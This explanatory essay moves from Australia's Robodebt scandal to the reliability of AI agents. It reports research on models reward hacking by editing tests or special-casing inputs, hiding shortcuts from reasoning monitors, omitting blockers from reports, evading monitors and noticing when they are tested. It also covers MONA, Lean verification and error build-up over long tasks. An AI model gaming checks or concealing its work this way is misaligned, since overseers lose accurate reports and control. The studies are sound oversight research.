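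A lawsuit worked where the other signals had failed, partly because the department couldn't keep it internal. The department had to answer before a judge, by a deadline, with an argument its own lawyers were willing to make. The inquiry's recommendations are meant to give the other signals some of the same force. They include publishing first-level tribunal decisions on significant legal questions, attaching legal advice to cabinet proposals, and giving officials three months to either finalise a draft opinion or record why they won't.

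### Refunds and settlements

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that Robodebt affected about 450,000 people. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

Recipients had meanwhile started a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. They received about A$112 million in 2022. The inquiry then revealed evidence that their lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 two recipients asked the court to reopen the settlement, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million, without admitting liability. A$475 million of this is compensation, and the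 rest covers legal and administrative costs.

The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, by which time about 125,000 people had registered. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments after an individual assessment are not due to start until mid-2028. The fixed payments proposed to the court for people who had repaid false debts ranged from A$750 to A$1,750. Individual claims can bring up to A$50,000 for physical or psychiatric injury, and people can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

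The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the original package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Justice Jonathan Beach, when he approved the settlement, criticised officials who had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions.

### Law and politics, or automation

There is a strong case that Robodebt was a failure of law and politics, and that the computer was incidental. The program was simple, and staff could divide by 26 without it. From July 2015, more than a year before the full online launch, officers ran a manual version that already relied on averaging far more heavily than before. In 2017 Tudge added a manual step that again involved a person in averaged debts, but the scheme still ran until late 2019. In both periods, the people involved were supposed to apply the faulty rule.

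Officials also knew about the legal problem before the system existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they prepared the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared four others, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors because the key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

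In the *Government Response* to the inquiry, Australian ministers stressed that three earlier governments had introduced, expanded and defended the scheme. The ministers had a reason to see it that way, because their political opponents had led those governments. Holmes had no such stake but came to a similar view, writing that whether anything like Robodebt could happen again would depend on the will of the government of the day.

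I would not let the automation off so lightly, if only because of the numbers.

Reviewing 20,000 cases a week in the old way would have taken roughly fifty times as many officers, and their wages would have reduced the savings the scheme was meant to produce. When the online system failed to cope, Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, which was partly why it became clear that the promised savings would never arrive. Officials chose an unlawful rule and protected it, and automation let them apply it cheaply to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone phoning an employer.

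The inquiry recommended that wherever the government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to a review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules. It also suggested a body to audit such systems, but not a general duty of human oversight like the one in European Union law for some AI systems. Publishing the rules in 2015 might well have stopped Robodebt, since any welfare lawyer could have spotted the averaging. But newspapers had explained the averaging to the public by January 2017, and the scheme still lasted almost three more years.

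## Coding agents and the tests that stand in for the task

Officials chose Robodebt's averaging rule, and the program only applied it. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software from a request in ordinary language, has to choose many such rules itself. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for "a page where customers can cancel an order". She doesn't say whether they can cancel after the parcel has shipped, or whether the refund covers postage. A human programmer would probably ask her about the parcel and guess about the postage. An agent may guess both and report that the page is finished, and the page will run smoothly whatever it guessed.

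In a traditional software project, people had a good chance to catch a wrong guess when the programmer discussed the request with the client, and another when a colleague read the code before it went live. Projects that use coding agents rely more on tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for the code doing what the owner wants. It is also often the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did on the attempts that scored well.

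### Asking or guessing

Coding agents don't disclose most of their wrong guesses. *ClarEval* (2026), which measures how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, finds that when agents get only one turn, their most common failure is to ignore the ambiguity and write code for the most likely reading. For example, an agent told to "clean up" a table deletes every row with a missing value, although the person may have wanted the gaps filled. Some agents notice that something is missing but ask "Can you provide more details?", which doesn't tell the person which details the agent needs. Others invent a condition, such as that the data is already sorted, and carry on. Stating an assumption is better than hiding it as long as a person reads it, but if the next reader is another agent, the assumption becomes part of that agent's instructions.

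Agents are better at working out what a request is for than at the details that decide whether the code is right. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the work logs of three coding agents, each running on six different models, with a checked list of what an engineer would need to establish before writing any code. All three covered the intent and scope of a request most reliably. Codex covered only 41.9 per cent of the points about what the data means, such as (to take an invented case) whether a stored price includes tax. The agents' plans thinned out in the same way as they approached the question of how to check the work:

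| Share of expected points covered | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and how to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

An agent can get a detail right without writing it down, so these figures probably understate what the agents took into account. But an agent that starts coding without a plan for verifying the change will rely on whatever tests it finds.

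Coding agents handle vague tasks much better when they can ask someone for the missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, replaced real bug reports with vaguer summaries and let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. Agents that could ask did up to 74 per cent better than those working from the summary alone. But the models were poor at telling a vague request from a complete one, so they often failed to recognise when they should ask.

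*SWE-Clar* (2026) measures separately how well coding agents learn a task's requirements and how well they build the software. The percentage of working programs alone cannot show which of these went wrong. The paper gives nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 incomplete requests for new software. Each model first questions a simulated client. It then gets one score for its answers to questions about the requirements and another for the share of its programs that pass every acceptance test, so a single wrong guess can fail a whole program. One weakness is that another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client, the supervisor and the judge. It may not behave like human clients, who forget things and change their minds. And if Luna misreads a requirement when playing the client, it may well repeat the mistake when judging.

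Developers can also train agents to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that got an agent to ask before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, in a set that isn't specific to programming. The agent correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 83.95 per cent of the time. This figure is more useful because an agent that queried everything would score 100 per cent on the first measure and soon exhaust its user. In a chain of agents, even a good question may not help. The website agent at the furniture firm could have asked what "cut tickets by 30 per cent" was for, but the question would have gone to the planner, which had made up the target.

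### When a proxy leaves something out

When an agent doesn't ask what is wanted, its one clear source of information is the tests, which always leave something out. The shop's tests might confirm that a cancelled order disappears from the list without checking whether the customer gets a refund or whether a stranger can cancel someone else's order. It isn't obvious that these gaps do harm, because an agent could still do the untested parts well, just as a school that measures only mathematics can still teach history well.

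*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features, such as the quality of the tested behaviour and the security of the code. More of any feature is better, but each requires resources, which are limited. True utility, meaning how good the outcome really is, depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. The paper proves that if a system keeps raising the proxy and eventually settles, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. This happens because the system can raise the proxy further by taking resources away from any omitted feature that is still above its minimum.

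Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between behaviour that the tests cover (x) and everything else (y). The tests reward only x. How much the owner loses depends on how her true utility, U, combines the two.

| x | y | U = √x + √y | U = ln x + ln y | U = x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
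| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit | 100 |

The proxy rises steadily in every row. With square roots, the owner loses about 30 per cent of her utility, and the loss stops there because y can't fall below zero. With logarithms, which suit an essential feature, the loss grows without limit as y approaches zero. With a plain sum, the owner loses nothing, because each extra hour on x exactly makes up for the hour taken from y.

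A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition for unlimited damage. For any level of true utility, the feasible outcomes at least that good must form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, this means that trading one feature for another indefinitely must eventually reduce true utility. The plain sum fails this condition because trading y for x never reduces the total. The condition holds exactly when maximising any proxy that omits a feature will push true utility down to any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

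In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the warning is sound but that this condition is the wrong one. He objects that the theorem depends on its last proviso. Omitted features may have a floor, as y does in the square-root column, and then maximising the proxy can even leave people better off than when they started. Suppose the agent begins by spending 10 hours on each part and leaving 80 unused, which gives the owner a utility of √10 + √10, or 6.3. To raise x, it first uses the idle hours and reaches 90 and 10, for a utility of 12.6. It then takes hours from y and finishes at 100 and 0, for a utility of 10. The owner ends up worse off than at the peak but better off than at the start.

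Neth also objects that the condition excludes any true utility with a worst possible value, even though proxies can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It requires that something the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible outcome with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the square-root example, this holds for an owner who starts at 50 and 50 but fails for one who starts at 10 and 10. So the danger of chasing test results depends partly on how good the software already is. A team with careful, secure code has more to lose than one whose program crashes every day, which may well gain from it.

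These theorems describe where a system ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. The most practical remedy Neth considers is to stop maximising once things start getting worse. This requires only a reliable sense of whether the real situation is improving, which is much less demanding than measuring everything that matters. Test results can't provide that sense, so somebody has to use the cancellation page or read its code.

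The model also assumes that the agent raises its score by working harder on what the tests cover. In practice, an agent can sometimes get a perfect score without doing even that work.

### Experiments on cheating

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that agents from several developers had reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring program or interfering with the task set-up. On a set of AI research problems, OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30 per cent of 128 runs, compared with fewer than 1 per cent on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought a likely reason was that the agent could read the whole scoring program on the research problems. An agent that can see exactly how its score is calculated can raise it by manipulating the calculation, which is often easier than solving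 the problem.

When METR's researchers asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, the model answered that it did not. This suggests that the agents hadn't misunderstood the task, unlike the agents that guessed at "clean up". Clearer instructions therefore don't necessarily help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives hacking rates for one task under different wordings. The original prompt led to hacking in 80 per cent of runs, and a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended led to hacking in 95 per cent. The increase could easily be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

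It is often hard to tell whether a solution is a hack or just clever. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests in ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the task's written description. Some versions change the expected answer in one test, and others add a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description if the two disagree, so an honest agent must fail the tests and any pass is cheating.

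The models often passed by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, built from real software repositories, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested cases and treated them specially, or changed how the program compared two answers. A reviewer could spot edited tests immediately but might take longer to see what was wrong with an altered comparison.

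These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, where honest work can succeed, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But contradictory requirements are common in real projects, and the experiment shows what affects an agent's response to them. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating but also deprived the agent of useful feedback. A strict instruction to stop if the tests were wrong worked very well for GPT-5 on the smaller tasks, unlike the request in MIRI's table. The instruction told the model what to do instead of cheating, which may explain the difference.

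The change most relevant to human oversight let the agent stop and flag the task for a person. With this option, OpenAI's models cheated on about a tenth of the tasks in one set, down from about half. It helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 much less. An agent with no way to report that a task is broken must either fail or cheat, and its training has rewarded it for passing. If someone responds to the flag, it restores human review when it is most useful.

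### Agents that stop mentioning it

If people can't rule out cheating, they can still look for it in a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that plans a shortcut often mentions it there. Penalising the model for these mentions can remove the evidence without stopping the behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no released product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts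 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown. In a similar Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, Robodebt officials who learned that averaging might be unlawful removed the word from their brief but kept the averaging.

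Agents also omit information from what they tell users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses this as "blocker deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

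A missing file is a smaller problem than a rigged test, but it can also lead someone to approve work that rests on a guess. Suppose the shop's agent can't find the table of postage charges, so it fills in a flat rate and reports that refunds now work. The owner reads the report, her last chance to catch the guess, and approves the page. If the report had mentioned the missing table, she could have fixed the problem in a minute.

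Developers' own safety tests have a related problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is a proxy for good behaviour in use, and the proxy is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested.

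### Rewarding each step

Another approach is to change what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an early action with everything that follows from it, so a model can learn to do something slightly odd at step two because it makes cheating possible at step nine. An overseer who looks at step two alone may see nothing wrong. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, removes the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted because each action earns credit only for its own step, and the foresight comes from an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help later. If *r* is the reward at a step and γ, a number up to 1, is the weight given to the future, the difference looks like this:

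ordinary credit for step t = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

MONA credit for step t = r(t) + the overseer's approval of step t

In one programming experiment, a model wrote tests for a task and then wrote code, and its reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. Suppose the code passes demanding tests half the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.5 for demanding tests and 1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. If the overseer rates demanding tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.1, MONA favours demanding tests regardless of whether the code later passes. These numbers are invented, but the trained models behaved this way. Ordinary training raised the measured reward while the code got worse, whereas MONA produced better code with a lower measured reward.

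In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and its reward was biased by applicants' nationality. The summary was not supposed to pass the nationality on to the decision step. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the information in the summary, but MONA did not. A third experiment used a simple grid world, where a simulated agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in more than one, which MONA also prevented. In all of these cases, the overseer could prevent the cheating without detecting it, by not rewarding the step that prepared it.

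The drawback is that a MONA agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. A programmer might reorganise a whole database to prepare for a feature due months later. If the overseer sees only disruption, a MONA agent will learn not to do this, while an agent trained in the ordinary way could have learned that it helps. In the grid world, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on how the overseer decided what to approve. When approval involved too little foresight, the agent didn't cheat but was less effective. When approval was based on the results the agent actually achieved, the cheating returned, because the agent had learned to fake those results.

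MONA also doesn't prevent shortcuts that fit into a single step. *MONA* presents this as a good trade, since an overseer is more likely to catch a hack that is visible all at once. That seems right for rigged tests, though it assumes the overseer understands each step. A person can't review every step of millions of training runs, so in practice another model has to review most of them, and an agent may then learn what that model tends to approve.

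### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a check that is much harder to cheat. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Because ordinary software tests try only some inputs, a program can pass them by recognising those inputs and treating them specially. This doesn't work for a proof about all whole numbers, which has to cover every one.

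On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. No group of specialists could quickly read so many papers. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 325 of them (45 per cent) came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after it posted the collection. Several readers can miss a wrong sign in an ordinary manuscript, but Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on it.

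When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, given Lean's axioms. Nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof or understand the argument. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because it has access only to the formal version.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Dividing by zero also gives 0, by convention. These choices are convenient for people who know about them, but a formula copied from a textbook may mean something slightly different in Lean. A statement can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. Someone who accidentally assumes that a number is both larger and smaller than 5 can prove anything about it, and the proof will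 be valid. A model that has trouble proving the intended statement could arrive at such a version by mistake, or because training rewarded it for any proof that the kernel accepts.

The reader therefore has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which Lean can print. This still requires a person, but there is much less to read, perhaps a page of definitions instead of eighty pages of argument. This check is easiest for famous problems. Mowshowitz noted the November 2026 announcement of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what that hypothesis says, and its formal statement takes a few lines. The reader has more to check for a new result in a specialised field, where the model may have supplied its own definitions.

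Programmers also prove things about some parts of their software. The cancellation page could come with a proof that no customer ever gets a refund larger than the original payment. But nobody has a formal statement of what the shop owner wants, which would have to specify exactly when a customer may cancel and what the shop pays back. If the agent writes that statement as well, it will include its guess about postage, and the kernel will confirm that the code follows it.

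## How errors build up over long tasks

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten. Most work has no such check. When an agent plans a conference or prepares a company's accounts, a person may review the work only at the end, and by then a mistake at step 12 has affected much of what followed. How often someone should review the work depends on how fast errors accumulate, and a very simple model gives a first estimate.

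### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an agent to prepare her annual accounts. The job takes 100 steps, such as reading an invoice, converting a currency or adding up a column. In the model, every step succeeds with the same probability p regardless of the others, nobody repairs errors, and a single error ruins the accounts. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of producing correct accounts, or about 37 per cent.

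To find the length at which the agent has even odds, set pⁿ to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that 100 steps succeed | Steps at even odds | Steps at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slower than it is. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent on a test of single steps looks trivial, but it lets an agent do a week's work instead of an afternoon's. However, a shop owner wants accounts that are almost certainly right, and at that standard, shown in the last column, the manageable task is about 69 times shorter than at even odds of success.

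If a check after each step catches and repairs 90 per cent of errors, the error rate falls from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000, and the agent's chance of producing correct accounts rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. But a check can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that had to reconsider their answers sometimes replaced correct ones with wrong ones. If the check spoils one correct step in 200, the chance of correct accounts drops from 90 to 55 per cent. If it spoils more than about nine in 1,000, the owner would be better off without it. When errors are rare, nearly every step the check examines is already correct, so it has far more opportunities to do harm than good.

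Li and colleagues use the same formula to decide how far apart checkpoints can be. They set τ, the lowest acceptable probability that work reaches a checkpoint without errors. The longest permissible stretch is then ln τ / ln p steps, rounded down, which gives 13 steps when p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5. This version works even if errors aren't independent, as long as each step is at least 95 per cent likely to succeed when all the earlier ones have.

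In Li and colleagues' example of a 100-step task, each check repairs a faulty stretch 99 per cent of the time. With a check every 13 steps, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent. With a single check at the end, the chance is at most 1 per cent, because only one check can fail. That lower figure holds only if a checker can repair a hundred steps as reliably as thirteen and the agent has done nothing irreversible before the check. If the agent has already filed the accounts with the tax office, a check at the end comes too late. Li and colleagues therefore also want a check before every serious irreversible action.

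### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how language models perform over many steps when the task needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

In a group of small open models, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. After 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen to about 50 per cent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive job with practice.

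Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns before asking for the next answer. When the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Inserting wrong totals lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. They call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. In models with over 200 billion parameters, length alone caused almost no loss of accuracy, but the models' own errors still lowered it.

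So errors are not independent. Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because the model has no errors to imitate until it makes the first one, but it does make that first error more damaging. Suppose the shop owner's agent first slips at step 30, and its error rate then rises from 1 to 10 per cent. She can expect about eight wrong entries instead of about two. Catching the first mistake quickly therefore prevents more damage than it would if errors were independent.

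The effect largely disappeared in reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the models can't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns from the conversation helped, while telling them to verify their own answers helped only partly.

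Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models could reliably add no more than about six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. The true error rate per step may be slightly higher, since a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. However, all these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

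Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Each turn of the task has one right answer and requires no interpretation. If the shop owner's agent decides at step 3 to count the rent on her flat as a business expense, it can carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong accounts.

### Twenty edits to a document

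Real work usually involves changing existing material, such as a ledger, a timetable or a recipe. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits by a model. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography.

Edited documents are hard to grade because there is rarely a single correct version. Laban and colleagues avoided the problem by using edits that a model can undo. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each kind of expense, and then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original. A separate program for each field compares the result with the original by content and ignores the wording. The one for recipes treats 200 grams of butter and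 0.2 kilograms as the same but marks down 800 grams.

Each of 19 models made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on each document. Every edit ran in a fresh session, so the model saw the current version of the document but not the original or its own earlier work. The table gives the share of content that survived with the three best models. The last column shows the share that would have survived if every round trip had done as much damage as the first.

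| | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

On average, the three models damaged a quarter of the content, and all 19 models damaged half. This is less than a constant rate of damage would have produced. Some documents are probably much more fragile than others, so they break early while the others survive. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones. But when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for a few models, the damage kept growing, and GPT-5.4's score dropped below 60 per cent.

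Most of the damage came suddenly, although the averages make it look gradual. Round trips in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62 per cent of runs had no such failure. Someone who checked a handful of edits would mostly have seen nearly perfect work and might reasonably have stopped checking.

Better models also made errors that were harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced mistakes. The owner of a ledger will probably notice if March is missing, but not if one payment in March has changed from 415 to 451. The next session won't detect the change either, since it has no copy of the original. In this respect the experiment fits the simple model's assumption that nobody repairs errors. It fits less well with the assumption that every error is fatal, because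 a wrong tip at the end of a recipe matters much less than quadrupling the butter.

Performance varied a lot between fields. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with practically no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues link this to training, since models do best where developers can check answers automatically. Four OpenAI models did 6 points worse on average when they had tools to run code and edit files than when they wrote out the new document themselves. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up, though, and say a better one might do more.

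The newest models in the test date from March 2026, and their successors very likely score higher. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 per cent after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5 per cent. But a quick trial of a newer model wouldn't show how much it has improved. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 per cent after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 per cent after 20. The test also measures only work that nobody checks, whereas in an office someone would probably open the ledger at some point during 20 edits.

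### Time horizons

Researchers can count the steps in a sum or a round trip, but not in most jobs, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent six times on each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

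In early 2025 the leading model on this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 20. A constant error rate would put the 80 per cent horizon at 18 minutes, so the simple formula fits fairly well. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time over the whole record at about 196 days, and warned that the task set contained few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

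An agent with a 27-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that long, which is about three working days. By the simple formula, it would complete an eight-hour task 81 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent reliability the task would have to be about 23 minutes long, and for 99.9 per cent little more than two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend and may well be right, but a firm that wants to remove a human checkpoint needs the actual figure.

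The formula may not give that figure, because tasks don't become harder for models in proportion to the time they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

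Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain, because METR often has only a few successful attempts at a task and sometimes none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore much better established than the length of task any particular model can do.

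METR's standard tasks are self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria that a program can check. This makes the comparison with people fair, but it removes the gaps an agent would have to fill by guessing. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

### What counts as success

An agent that succeeds half the time might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have given the same result all six times.

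The difference matters when somebody has to decide how to use the agent. The second column of this table assumes that tasks with mixed results are coin tosses:

| | Every task is a coin toss | A third always succeed, a third always fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of six runs succeeds | 98% | 66% |
| All six runs succeed | 2% | 34% |

Researchers usually write the second row as pass@6 and the third as pass^6. The second row is the right measure if a reliable check can pick out the good attempt, as with Lean proofs. The third matters for an agent that does the same job repeatedly, such as answering refund requests, where every failure harms a customer. METR's finding is encouraging for repeated jobs, because a firm can learn which tasks the agent does reliably. But running the agent again won't repair errors on the third of the tasks where it fails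 every attempt.

Evaluators also have to choose between grading the final result and grading each step. If the shop owner's agent adds £5 too much in one place and £5 too little in another, the total is correct, and a grader who looks only at the total will pass it. Grading each step would find both errors, but it requires a list of correct steps and can penalise an agent that took a different, equally good route. It can also be too lenient. Sinha and colleagues' step accuracy compares each new total with the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. An agent that makes one mistake at the start and then adds perfectly would score 99 out of 100, although all its totals are wrong. Agents can also exploit tests that grade only the result, so METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

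Programs can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but they tend to give higher scores than people do. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. Using a model as the judge may not solve this. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how similar two documents were, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from their purpose-built programs.

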